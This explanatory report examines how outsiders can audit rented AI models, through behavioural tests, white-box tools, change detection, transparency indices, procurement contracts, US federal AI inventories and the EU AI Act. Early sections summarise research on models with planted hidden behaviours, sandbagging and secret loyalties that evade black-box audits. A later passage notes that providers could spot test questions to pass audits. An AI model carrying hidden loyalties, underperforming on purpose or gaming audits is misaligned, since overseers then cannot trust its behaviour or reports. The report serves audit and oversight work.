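The size of the input space probably explains much of the difference between the stroke models and the language models. Twenty-one of the 25 facts about each patient were yes-or-no answers. Only 1,540 groups of patients can be defined by two or three "yes" answers, and a computer can check all of them quickly. The stroke models also returned an exact number for each patient. A hiring system that takes a whole resume and returns "advance" or "reject" has many more possible inputs and gives much less information with each output.

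Faults that appear often are also easier to find. The underestimated groups in the stroke data contained between 6% and 13% of patients, so even 100 random patients would almost certainly include someone affected. The agent in AuditBench could reliably find flattery and self-promotion through ordinary chat, because the models with those faults showed them in ordinary replies.

The agent rarely used random conversations to identify the model that was generous only to Anthropic's researchers, because such conversations seldom include someone from so small a group. With the tool that made the model write the user's messages, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. The invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour.

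Auditors also do better when they know what to look for. The script for the stroke models had to check for only three kinds of fault, and the test with names worked because someone thought to use names. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that output-only audits failed to uncover a narrow hidden behaviour when auditors didn't know whom it favoured, and seldom uncovered it even when they knew. But knowing the type of fault isn't always enough, since the team in the sandbagging game knew exactly what to look for and still did badly.

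Black-box auditing therefore seems to work well when inputs are few, faults are common and the auditor knows roughly what might be wrong. When those conditions don't hold, white-box access is more useful in principle. It is the only way to distinguish two networks that always give the same outputs, like the pair built by He and colleagues. In practice, the available white-box tools have found fewer planted behaviours than the best black-box tools, at least in AuditBench. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the important failures that behavioural tests miss.

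This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models, faults and auditors. A better test would give equally skilled auditors the same mix of clean and faulty models and vary only their access to the models' internals.

### What a company's own records can reveal

An auditor can also learn about a model without querying it or looking inside, by reading its developer's reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of its August 2026 report. The public version is redacted.

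Testing a model's answers cannot show how well a company monitors its models, but internal records might. Similarly, the hypothetical employer can test the hiring system as often as it likes without learning whether the vendor investigates complaints.

But the review depended on what Anthropic had chosen to write down, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions in response to its comments. But readers had to take the reviewers' word for that, and Anthropic could have blocked a damaging review under the same terms.

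METR had much more access for its next review. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research and development.

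These reviews have no answer key, unlike the planted-fault tests. They are expert judgements, and nobody can calculate how often such judgements are right.

### The cost of letting auditors in

Some of companies' reasons for refusing deeper access are good. A competitor could use stolen weights or training methods, and a criminal could use a stolen model without its safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

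Deeper audits also take time and expertise. The sandbagging team spent 240 person-hours on five models. In AuditBench, the raw output of the white-box tools was too long and noisy for an agent to use, so the researchers had to filter it in several stages and keep adjusting the tools. A small employer would struggle to do this work even if the model company provided the weights.

Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard against leaks. The first is technical. The company keeps the model on its own computers and lets auditors run white-box tests remotely, without copying the weights. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. However, some test results could let someone reconstruct the weights, so the company might need to object to particular requests, and someone independent would have to settle any disputes.

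The second safeguard is physical. Auditors work at the company's offices, in a secure room if necessary, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. The third is legal and can be modeled on financial auditing, where auditors sign confidentiality agreements, follow common professional standards and must avoid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a company's employees may be a bigger risk than its auditors, since rival companies regularly try to hire them.

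Anthropic recently gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Сизов (2026), a Ukrainian news report titled *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Under the contract, Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in a few agreed categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

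This protects an honest auditor much better than a right of veto. Some questions about independence remain, because the company still chooses whom to admit. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. A developer could also refuse this kind of access altogether, unless a law or contract required it.

Because access varies so much, Casper and colleagues want every auditor to report what they could see and which methods they used. If the hiring system's vendor told the employer that an independent auditor had found no serious problems, the employer would need to know whether the auditor had spent a month examining the weights and training records or had only submitted resumes for an afternoon.

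## What can a company find out about a model it rents?

The hypothetical employer can't send an auditor to the model company, because its only contract is with the vendor. It can test the vendor's product and read whatever the two companies publish. How much it can learn this way depends on what happens to an application after a recruiter uploads it.

### Following one application

| Step | What happens | What the employer can't see |
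|---|---|---|
| Employer to vendor | A recruiter uploads the application to the vendor's product. | Whether a filter discards it before the language model reads it |
| Vendor to model company | The vendor's software adds instructions and sends the text to a named model. | The instructions, and which model and version the vendor asked for |
| Arrival at the model company | The company may add hidden instructions, run safety filters and choose between several models. | The instructions and filters, the choice of model and the exact version that answers |
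| Inside the model | The network computes a reply. | The weights, the activations and the training data |
| Back to the employer | The model company may filter the reply, and the vendor's software turns it into "advance" or "reject". | The model's original reply and any changes to it |
| Afterwards | Both companies may keep logs. | The logs, unless the companies share them |

The vendor sees more than the employer because it wrote its own instructions and chose the model. But it is also a customer, and it can't see most of the model company's part of the process. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents and interfaces of nine model companies. They couldn't measure how the companies route requests between models, because none of the nine includes that information in its replies.

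The vendor might also rent the model through a *host*, a company that runs other companies' models, and the host can make its own changes. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, by default applies content filters that OpenAI's own service doesn't have, so the same OpenAI model can behave differently on each. Hosts may also *quantize* a model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save money. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI told customers the precision at which it runs each model.

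Information about the model passes down the same chain, from the model company to the vendor to the employer. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes how a company that builds a product on someone else's model might use the model's documentation to assess risks and then write documentation for its own product. The AI Act requires some of this, but if the model company leaves something out, the vendor may be unable to supply it to the employer.

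### Why an old score may not describe today's model

If the vendor measured its system's 94% agreement with recruiters in January and the employer reads the figure in June, it may apply to a model the vendor no longer uses.

In an early demonstration of this problem, Chen, Zaharia and Zou showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed substantially over several months in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour, according to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026).

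Companies often let customers request a model by an *alias*, a fixed name that points to different versions over time. DeepSeek's release notes list ten releases under the alias "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months. A careful vendor could have kept track of them, but an employer that saw only the vendor's product probably wouldn't have known about them. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a *silent update* if it materially affects what users see and the company doesn't publicly disclose it.

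A model's behaviour can also change while its version stays the same. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) give two examples from 2025 in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. The chatbot Grok had three incidents on the social network X because of altered instructions, which they attribute to rogue employees or bad updates. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. Nobody detected these faults for weeks, so a provider may not tell its customers about a change because it doesn't know about it.

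Some sellers may supply a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) studies resellers that sell access to well-known models through their own accounts without documenting where the requests go. It directly audited 24 of their endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests). Some endpoints sold under one model's name gave answers with the fingerprint of another. A fingerprint is a pattern in the answers that helps to identify a model, so a mismatch is evidence of substitution but not proof. These resellers are a special case, and the finding gives little reason to suspect a vendor that rents directly from a model company.

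### Testing whether a model has changed

A customer can look for changes by comparing samples of a model's answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a *two-sample test*, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. If the vendor wanted to compare January's model with June's, it would work like this:

1. **Collect the first sample.** In January, the vendor sends 25 prompts to the model ten times each and saves the 250 answers.
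2. **Collect the second sample.** In June, it sends the same prompts with the same settings.
3. **Measure similarity.** For two answers to the same prompt, the similarity is the share of positions at which they have the same token.
4. **Calculate the distance.** The vendor averages the similarity between pairs of January answers, between pairs of June answers, and between January and June answers. The distance is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third. If the averages are 0.20, 0.22 and 0.195, the distance is 0.20 + 0.22 − 2 × 0.195 = 0.03.
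5. **Check whether chance could explain it.** The vendor shuffles the answers between the two months 1,000 times and recalculates the distance each time. If only four shuffles give a distance of 0.03 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the test reports a change.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that they had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that identifies their text). With false alarms limited to 5% and ten answers per prompt, the median *power*, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It usually detected a small amount of further training, even on an unrelated subject.

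They then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo, another company's model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, though the researchers say they didn't share the results with the company before publication.

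The vendor can't use the test to determine what caused a change, because a new model, filter or hidden instruction could each increase the distance. The distance also doesn't reliably show whether a change matters. On programming tasks, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

A result of no change isn't conclusive either, even with unlimited data, because the test compares answers one position at a time. Suppose one model answers a prompt with "advance, strong" half the time and "reject, weak" the other half, while another answers "advance, weak" half the time and "reject, strong" the other half. Both models use the same words equally often in each position, so the distance is zero, even though they never give the same answer.

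The vendor also needs a reliable first sample. For Llama, Gao and colleagues could get one by running the published weights themselves. A customer of a closed model can only compare the model's answers with its earlier ones. The customer can therefore find out whether the model has changed since January, but not whether January's model was the one the company tested for safety.

The employer would find an update harder to detect than the vendor would, because the product returns only "advance" or "reject". If an update raised one applicant's chance of advancing from 50% to 60%, the employer would have to submit that application about 390 times before the update and 390 times after it to have an 80% chance of noticing. It could pool results from many applications, but changes in opposite directions might then cancel out. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would also produce about 18 false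 alarms a year.

Chauvin and colleagues found a cheaper way to detect changes to a model, for customers who can control its settings. They look for prompts where two possible first tokens are almost equally likely. At the setting with the least randomness, most prompts always get the same first token, but these prompts get different ones when repeated. A tiny change to the model can break the tie and sharply change the mix of answers. The researchers sent each candidate prompt three times and kept those that got more than one answer. Their method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier black-box methods, and they tried it on 131 endpoints. The vendor could probably use it, but the employer couldn't unless the product exposed those settings.

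A provider that wants to cheat can make all of these tests easier to pass. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that it could recognise test questions and answer them with the advertised model, or mix answers from the real and substitute models to hide the difference. The paper also discusses secure hardware that could prove which model is running, but the provider would have to install it.

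### What model companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models (roughly what the AI Act calls general-purpose AI models). This edition, from December 2025, used 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that went into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by an average of almost ten points.

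The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2024 average was 58, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because the researchers kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged, made some others stricter and added new companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's summary page, 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

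Companies disclosed least about their training data. They earned an average of 15% of the points for describing properties of that data, such as its size and languages, compared with 25% for information on how people use their models and 26% for computing power. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

The index also found that 12 of the 13 companies published scores for their models' abilities, but only two released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. If the test questions were in a model's training data, its score could partly reflect memorization.

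A company's total score on the index isn't a good guide for an employer choosing a hiring tool. The index gives one point for disclosing how much water training used and another for explaining how the company numbers and retires its models, but only the second disclosure would help the employer keep track of changes. A company can also earn some points by saying that it doesn't have the information and naming who does.

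Every company in the index earned the point for publishing a change log, but these logs can leave out changes that matter. Abraham and Bucknall found that most of the logs they examined covered new models and prices, while fewer than half of the companies documented how the behaviour of existing versions had changed.

The most detailed public documents are usually *system cards*, which some companies call model cards. They report on a model's tests and safeguards. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, has more than 200 pages and compares the model with earlier ones. The hiring vendor could use it to learn which dangers Anthropic tested for and how the model did, but would still need to test its own product.

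It can also be hard to match a system card to the model a customer is renting. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request a dated version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card that identifies which dated version was tested. Anthropic does better, since it says it ran the Opus 4.7 evaluations on the final released version, but some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to assess risk, but the figures may not describe the model that customers get.

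None of the nine companies gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one described in the safety report. Seven of them publish numerical safety results, so a general lack of testing doesn't explain this.

### Why companies withhold information

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies treat their computing power as a competitive advantage. Publishing a model's risks could also make it easier for people the model harms to sue. One company that declined to take part in the index said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses.

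Security is a stronger reason for secrecy in some cases. Weights need protection from theft, and someone who knew exactly how a safety filter worked might find it easier to evade. But companies can often describe their protections in general terms without revealing much. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding certain other information, yet both earned the index's point for describing how they prevent theft of their models.

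IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. IBM may have less to lose than some companies, though. It estimates that one of its Granite models cost $10 million to build, and details of how a company built a far more expensive model would be worth more to a competitor. Trade secrecy is a much weaker excuse for withholding a dated version number or a notice that a filter has changed, because neither would help a competitor build a model.

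### What a buyer can ask for

Large buyers struggle with these problems too. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies. The sample doesn't represent all federal purchases, but officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed said they had trouble getting technical experts, writing requirements and contract terms, and testing AI.

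To save time, the Federal Emergency Management Agency bought an AI tool for disaster planning through an existing contract, then found that it couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase. Officials on Maven, a military project that analyses images, said they couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliverables because early contracts lacked clear requirements. They are adding performance measures before they award the next contracts.

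White House guidance from 2025 encourages agencies to test AI before buying it and to keep monitoring it afterwards. For independent evaluations, it recommends test data that the vendor can't access and that resembles what the system will receive in use. The invented employer could follow this advice by keeping a private set of past applications. It would also need contract terms for the problems specific to a rented model.

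*Version pinning* would require the vendor to use a fixed version of the model instead of an alias. Five of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined document a way to do this. But pinning doesn't prevent changes to filters or hidden instructions. It also delays improvements as well as new faults, and it can't last indefinitely because companies retire old versions. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, though Amazon's service listed it until September.

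The employer could also ask for notice of changes to the parts that pinning doesn't cover. Abraham and Bucknall have proposed disclosure rules for regulators that the employer could adapt for a contract. The provider would have to re-evaluate a model after a large change in its abilities or refusals, and update the documentation if the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts drifted too far. It would also have to report, within a set time, changes to components such as instructions, filters and routing. The rules could only cover changes the provider knew about, so they wouldn't have helped during the weeks when nobody had noticed the faults in Claude's infrastructure.

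Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that customers do some of this checking themselves. A customer would write down how the model is allowed to behave, build tests for the main risks, and block any update that fails them. In exploratory trials on several model versions, tests aimed at specific risks revealed declines that overall scores did not show. The plan depends on pinning, because a customer can't block an update that the model company has already applied.

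When the vendor supplies test results, the contract could require them to cover the whole product and to state the model version, the date and the kind of applications tested. It could also give the employer audit rights, such as access to the vendor's instructions and to the logs of disputed decisions. If the vendor has logged the input and pinned the model version, it could rerun a rejected application with one detail changed, as an applicant might request. But the vendor can't hand over records it doesn't have, so if the model company hasn't agreed to share its own logs, the employer can audit only the vendor. A small employer may not have the bargaining power to get even those audit rights.

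The buyer should also check that it is allowed to test the model. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies' terms could restrict outside benchmarking. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly, while the other five restrict use of the service for competing products. An employer that checks its own hiring tool is unlikely to count as a competitor, but a research group whose main work is comparing models might reasonably worry that it would.

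### Running an open-weight model instead

The vendor could avoid many of these problems by using an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone can download. If it ran the model on its own computers, nobody else could change it. It could also calculate a *hash* of the files, a short code that would almost certainly change if the files did. An auditor would have white-box access without needing the model company's permission.

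Open-weight models are good enough for this to be a realistic choice. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best of them are about four months behind the best closed models. But the largest need expensive hardware, so many customers rent them from hosts and again have to trust someone else to run the right version. One host, Replicate, identifies each version by a hash and keeps old versions available. Customers can request the exact version they tested, but they still rely on Replicate to run it.

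A vendor can have a model's weights without knowing how the developer trained it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. There are exceptions outside that sample, such as a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. In the transparency index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, though all five had released the weights of their main models.

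The vendor would also need people who could study the weights, and the employer would need some way to judge their work. Méloux and colleagues found that even a tiny network had thousands of explanations that passed the tests. A vendor with a few engineers could more easily use the weights for practical jobs, such as keeping the version fixed or reducing a bias it had already found, than for explaining why the model rejected a particular applicant.

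## What does an inventory of deployed AI systems record?

An employer can record that it uses a hiring system even if it can't explain the system. Compiling an inventory of deployed systems takes far less expertise than an audit, and many governments now publish theirs. The US federal inventory is among the most detailed, so its form is a good guide to what an inventory can contain.

### The fields of an entry

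The White House budget office, OMB, writes the questions that federal agencies answer about each use of AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists all the questions, which the table groups by subject.

| Fields | Question they answer |
|---|---|
| Name, agency, bureau and contact address | Who uses the system? |
| Problem to solve, expected benefits and topic | What is it for? |
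| Stage of development and start date | Is it in use, and since when? |
| High-impact or not | Could it seriously affect people's rights or safety? |
| Type of AI and description of outputs | What kind of technology is it, and what does it produce? |
| Bought or built in-house, vendor, and source code | Where did it come from? |
| Data, personal information and demographic variables | What information does it use? |
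| Security authorisation and privacy assessment | Which official approvals cover it? |
| Testing, impact assessment, independent review and monitoring* | Has anyone checked it? |
| Potential impacts* | What could it do to people? |
| Operator training, fail-safe, appeals and public feedback* | What can people do if it goes wrong? |

*Agencies have to answer these only for deployed, high-impact uses.

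OMB doesn't ask why a system behaves as it does. Its closest questions are about testing and review, and agencies answer most of them by choosing from a list. An agency can report that it tested a system but leave out the score, the test data and the failures. The invented employer's dashboard, with its 94% agreement rate, gives more evidence about behaviour than such a report does.

Agencies also have to name any demographic variables that a system explicitly uses. This requirement covers only the inputs, but a model can infer race or gender from other details, as models may have done in the hiring study by Karvonen and Marks. OMB doesn't ask for the model's name or version, so a reader usually can't match an entry to a system card.

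One entry describes a real counterpart to the employer's tool, an "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool" that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has deployed and classes as high-impact. *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, a page that AI Analytics compiled from OMB's official file, lists the vendor as "AIS" and the appeal process as in progress. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the entry's answer about potential impacts was that they "will be identified during AI Impact Assessment", even though the tool was already in use. A rejected applicant could learn from the entry that ICE uses such a tool, but not which model it runs on or why it rejected them.

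### Do entries name the vendor or the model?

In 2025, agencies reported 445 high-impact uses but filled in the vendor field for only 115 (26%). Of those 115 entries, 98 name an outside company, product or institution, and 11 contain placeholders such as "AI Service Provider" or "Law Enforcement Sensitive". Two name a government department, three describe open-source development and one gives a programming language, Python. None names a language model or a version, and the closest are four that name OpenAI.

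A blank vendor field doesn't always mean the inventory omits a supplier, because the agency may have built the system itself or put the product's name in the title. The Department of Veterans Affairs left the vendor field blank for all 215 of its high-impact uses, but one of its titles begins with "Forescout", the name of a security company.

Agencies also name products in other inventory fields. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counted 102 uses of some version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 of Anthropic's Claude. But a product name doesn't show which version of a model an agency uses.

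### How the US inventory changed

Das and colleagues compared three years of the inventory. (A palimpsest, as in their title, is a manuscript page that someone has scraped and written over.)

| Year | Entries | Fields in the public file |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 10 |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 |

The inventory includes systems that are not in use. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, also from AI Analytics, lists 1,040 of the 2025 entries as deployed and 1,479 as not yet deployed. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* attributes part of the growth in entries to NASA, which disclosed more of its research uses. Government Executive reports 105% growth for the year because it starts from a lower 2024 count.

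To see what agencies had changed, the researchers had to find the same use in different years. This was difficult because the 2024 file has no identification numbers and agencies often renamed their systems. Das and colleagues first linked entries from the same agency whose titles matched. They scored the remaining pairs from 0 to 1:

score = 0.72 × title similarity + 0.20 × description similarity + 0.08 × bureau similarity

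Software then proposed the best one-to-one matches, and one of the researchers reviewed the stronger candidates. The pair "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" scored 0.48, just high enough for review, and the reviewer rejected the match. The method linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025, but only 150 across all three years. A use without a link may have ended or just been renamed.

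In 2024, agencies labelled some uses "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", and in 2025 a single "high-impact" category replaced both labels. Of the 272 linked uses that had either label in 2024, agencies classified 228 as high-impact in 2025, so they no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for the other 44 (16%).

Agencies moved 28 of the 44 directly to "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and gave none for 18 of them. The other 16 went to "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which required a justification. That category had 110 uses, and agencies justified 109 of them with 69 different texts. The Department of Justice used one sentence for all 32 of its uses.

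Some of these decisions may have been right, and 13 linked uses moved the other way, from neither label in 2024 to high-impact in 2025. But without specific reasons, readers can't tell whether an agency was correcting a label or avoiding questions. Within the Justice Department, the Office of Justice Programs classed PATTERN, a tool that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not.

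Das and colleagues also compared answers to four questions that were mandatory for the same uses in both years. The questions covered how the agency obtained the system, and the system's data, use of personal information and security authorisation. The Department of Justice supplied 89% of the answers that were new in 2025, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. Changes in the inventory therefore depended more on how these two departments filled in the form than on changes in the AI.

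The 2025 inventory omits some useful information that appeared in 2024. Veterans Affairs had listed race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status among the features used by its Care Assessment Needs Score, but it left that field blank in 2025. Nothing in the inventory suggests that the system had changed.

### Questions not asked and questions not answered

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a register may lack information about appeals. In a *structural omission*, the register has no field for the information. In a *reporting omission*, the field exists but the agency left it blank. A government can fix the first by adding a field to the form and the second by making agencies complete it.

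Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from national registers and international databases, covering 72 countries, and sorted the records' fields into 23 kinds of information. Every source included the name of the system and the organisation responsible for it, but only the US inventory had a field for appeals. Only the Dutch and US sources had one for risks, and only the French and US sources had one for outside evaluation.

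The US inventory covered 21 of the 23 kinds of information, but on average agencies had filled in only 54.9% of each field's eligible entries. Argentina's register was complete but covered only five. A ranking by completeness would put Argentina first, even though a half-finished US entry may well contain more information.

A blank can also mean that the question didn't apply. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* reports no answer on safeguards such as testing and appeals for about 71% of the 445 high-impact uses, but agencies had to answer only for the 227 that were deployed. Das and colleagues found that agencies had left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 of these deployed uses, or 45%. Veterans Affairs left 94 of those blanks. After a deadline in April 2026, it completed its answers on risk management for most of its uses and moved the others to categories that didn't require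 answers.

A completed field can still be wrong. According to Das and colleagues, GAO reviewed 20 agencies' inventories in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. OMB has changed the form twice since then, so this finding isn't an estimate of today's error rate.

Different lists of the same government's AI systems can also overlap little. Britain's own register had 133 records, and Public Sector Tech Watch, a European database, had 135 for Britain. Das and Guha could confirm only six systems in both, although differences in naming may have hidden other matches.

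Germany has no national register of AI systems, but at least five state and federal projects publish some information about them. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) audits two of those projects against a checklist based on a proposal for a national register. It finds several gaps, particularly in the documentation of training data and risk assessments.

Peljto and colleagues also point out that neither the Dutch national standard nor one developed by a network of European cities has a field for linking to a model card. With such a link, most people could read the short entry, while specialists could go on to the model's documentation. Adding the field would be an easy improvement, though a model card doesn't contain the internal reason for a decision either.

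### The EU database

The EU AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, which the European Commission runs under Article 71. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that Article 49 requires providers to register themselves and their systems before putting the systems on the market. The requirement covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, except for critical infrastructure systems, which providers register nationally.

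Annex VIII lists the information that each party has to submit:

| Who registers | Main information |
|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Contact details, the system's name and purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, its market status, the countries where it is available, any certificate, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use |
| Provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules | Contact details, the system's name and purpose, the exemption claimed and its market status |
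| Public authority that uses a high-risk system | Contact details, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and, where required, data protection |

In the hiring example, the vendor would register its product, but the employer wouldn't have to register because it is a private company. An applicant could learn from the database that the product exists, but not which private employers use it.

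The description of "operating logic" comes closest to giving an internal reason for a decision. But it is the provider's own summary of how the system works in general, so it wouldn't explain a particular rejection. Annex VIII also has no separate field for the general-purpose model behind a product.

The public can read most of the database, but only the Commission and certain national authorities can read the secure section for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. That section also requires less information. The US inventory is more open about law enforcement, since it publishes entries for 130 high-impact uses, though agencies can withhold some details.

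The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) shortened the registration form for providers that claim an exemption. A system in a sensitive area can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Providers previously had to summarise their grounds for claiming the exemption and list the countries where the system was available. The regulation deleted both fields to cut costs and make registration more proportionate.

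These providers must still register and document their assessment, and national authorities can ask to see it. The public can see which exemption a provider claims, but no longer the provider's explanation for it. That explanation will matter more from 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring start to apply.

### What an inventory is good for

An inventory helps auditors find systems to examine. Someone auditing hiring tools could search the US inventory for deployed, high-impact uses in human resources and find ICE's resume screener. The search would miss some systems, because the inventory excludes the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and national security systems. Agencies may also withhold entries for legal reasons, though OMB doesn't let them do so to avoid embarrassment.

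An entry can also show who is responsible for a system. Both ICE and US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) list Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app. According to ICE's entry, the technology company NEC supplies CBP, and ICE has no direct contract with NEC. ICE would probably have to go through CBP to get technical information from NEC.

Filling in the form can be useful even if few people read it. Peljto and colleagues describe a 2024 Dutch study in which registration made civil servants think about whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. But only 5% of entries in the Dutch register included a fundamental rights assessment, and outside watchdogs found the published information of limited use.

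When a supplier's technology has a fault, an inventory helps trace the systems that might share it. NEC appears in the vendor field of nine high-impact uses at four agencies within the Department of Homeland Security. A search for vendor fields containing only "NEC" would find just five, because the others contain text like "NEC (algorithm only)" or "CBP TVS, NEC Algorithm". The entries don't give software versions, so an investigator would still have to ask the four agencies which uses were affected, but that is much easier than questioning the whole government.

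The same kind of search can help when an agency has to stop using a product. After a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's software. The 25 listed uses of Claude would have given officials a place to start, although entries for other systems that used Claude may not have named it.

Tracing is harder for common office software. OMB lets agencies report 20 routine uses collectively, such as drafting documents and summarising long reports, unless a particular use is high-impact. In the separate file for these routine uses, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), for example, gives only the task, the product and a range for the number of users, such as 1–100. If Copilot had a fault, officials could tell which agencies might be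 affected, but not which documents or decisions.

None of these public lists identifies the people a system has affected. Investigators need an organisation's own records as well as its inventory to find them. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identification numbers and a record of past changes, which would make it easier to connect the inventory to those records.

NIST, the US standards agency, also calls for organisations to keep inventories, and a private organisation can record more than the public forms do. The invented employer could record the model and version behind its hiring tool, and the dates each version was in use, if its contract required the vendor to supply this information. If the model company later announced a fault in one version, the employer could use those dates and its application records to find everyone that version had rejected, and have a recruiter read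 their applications again.

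## What does the EU AI Act make providers and deployers disclose?

The EU AI Act requires companies to inform each other about their AI and to register some of it in the EU database. In hiring, the company that makes the model must document it for the vendor, the vendor must write instructions for the employer, and the employer must inform applicants. Most of these duties call for descriptions, and some call for scores. People disagree about whether any of them gives a rejected applicant a reason for the decision.

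### When the duties start

The Act applies in stages, and a European Union regulation of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and most of the rest of the Act |
| 2 December 2026 | The duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
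| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I |

The rules for hiring were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

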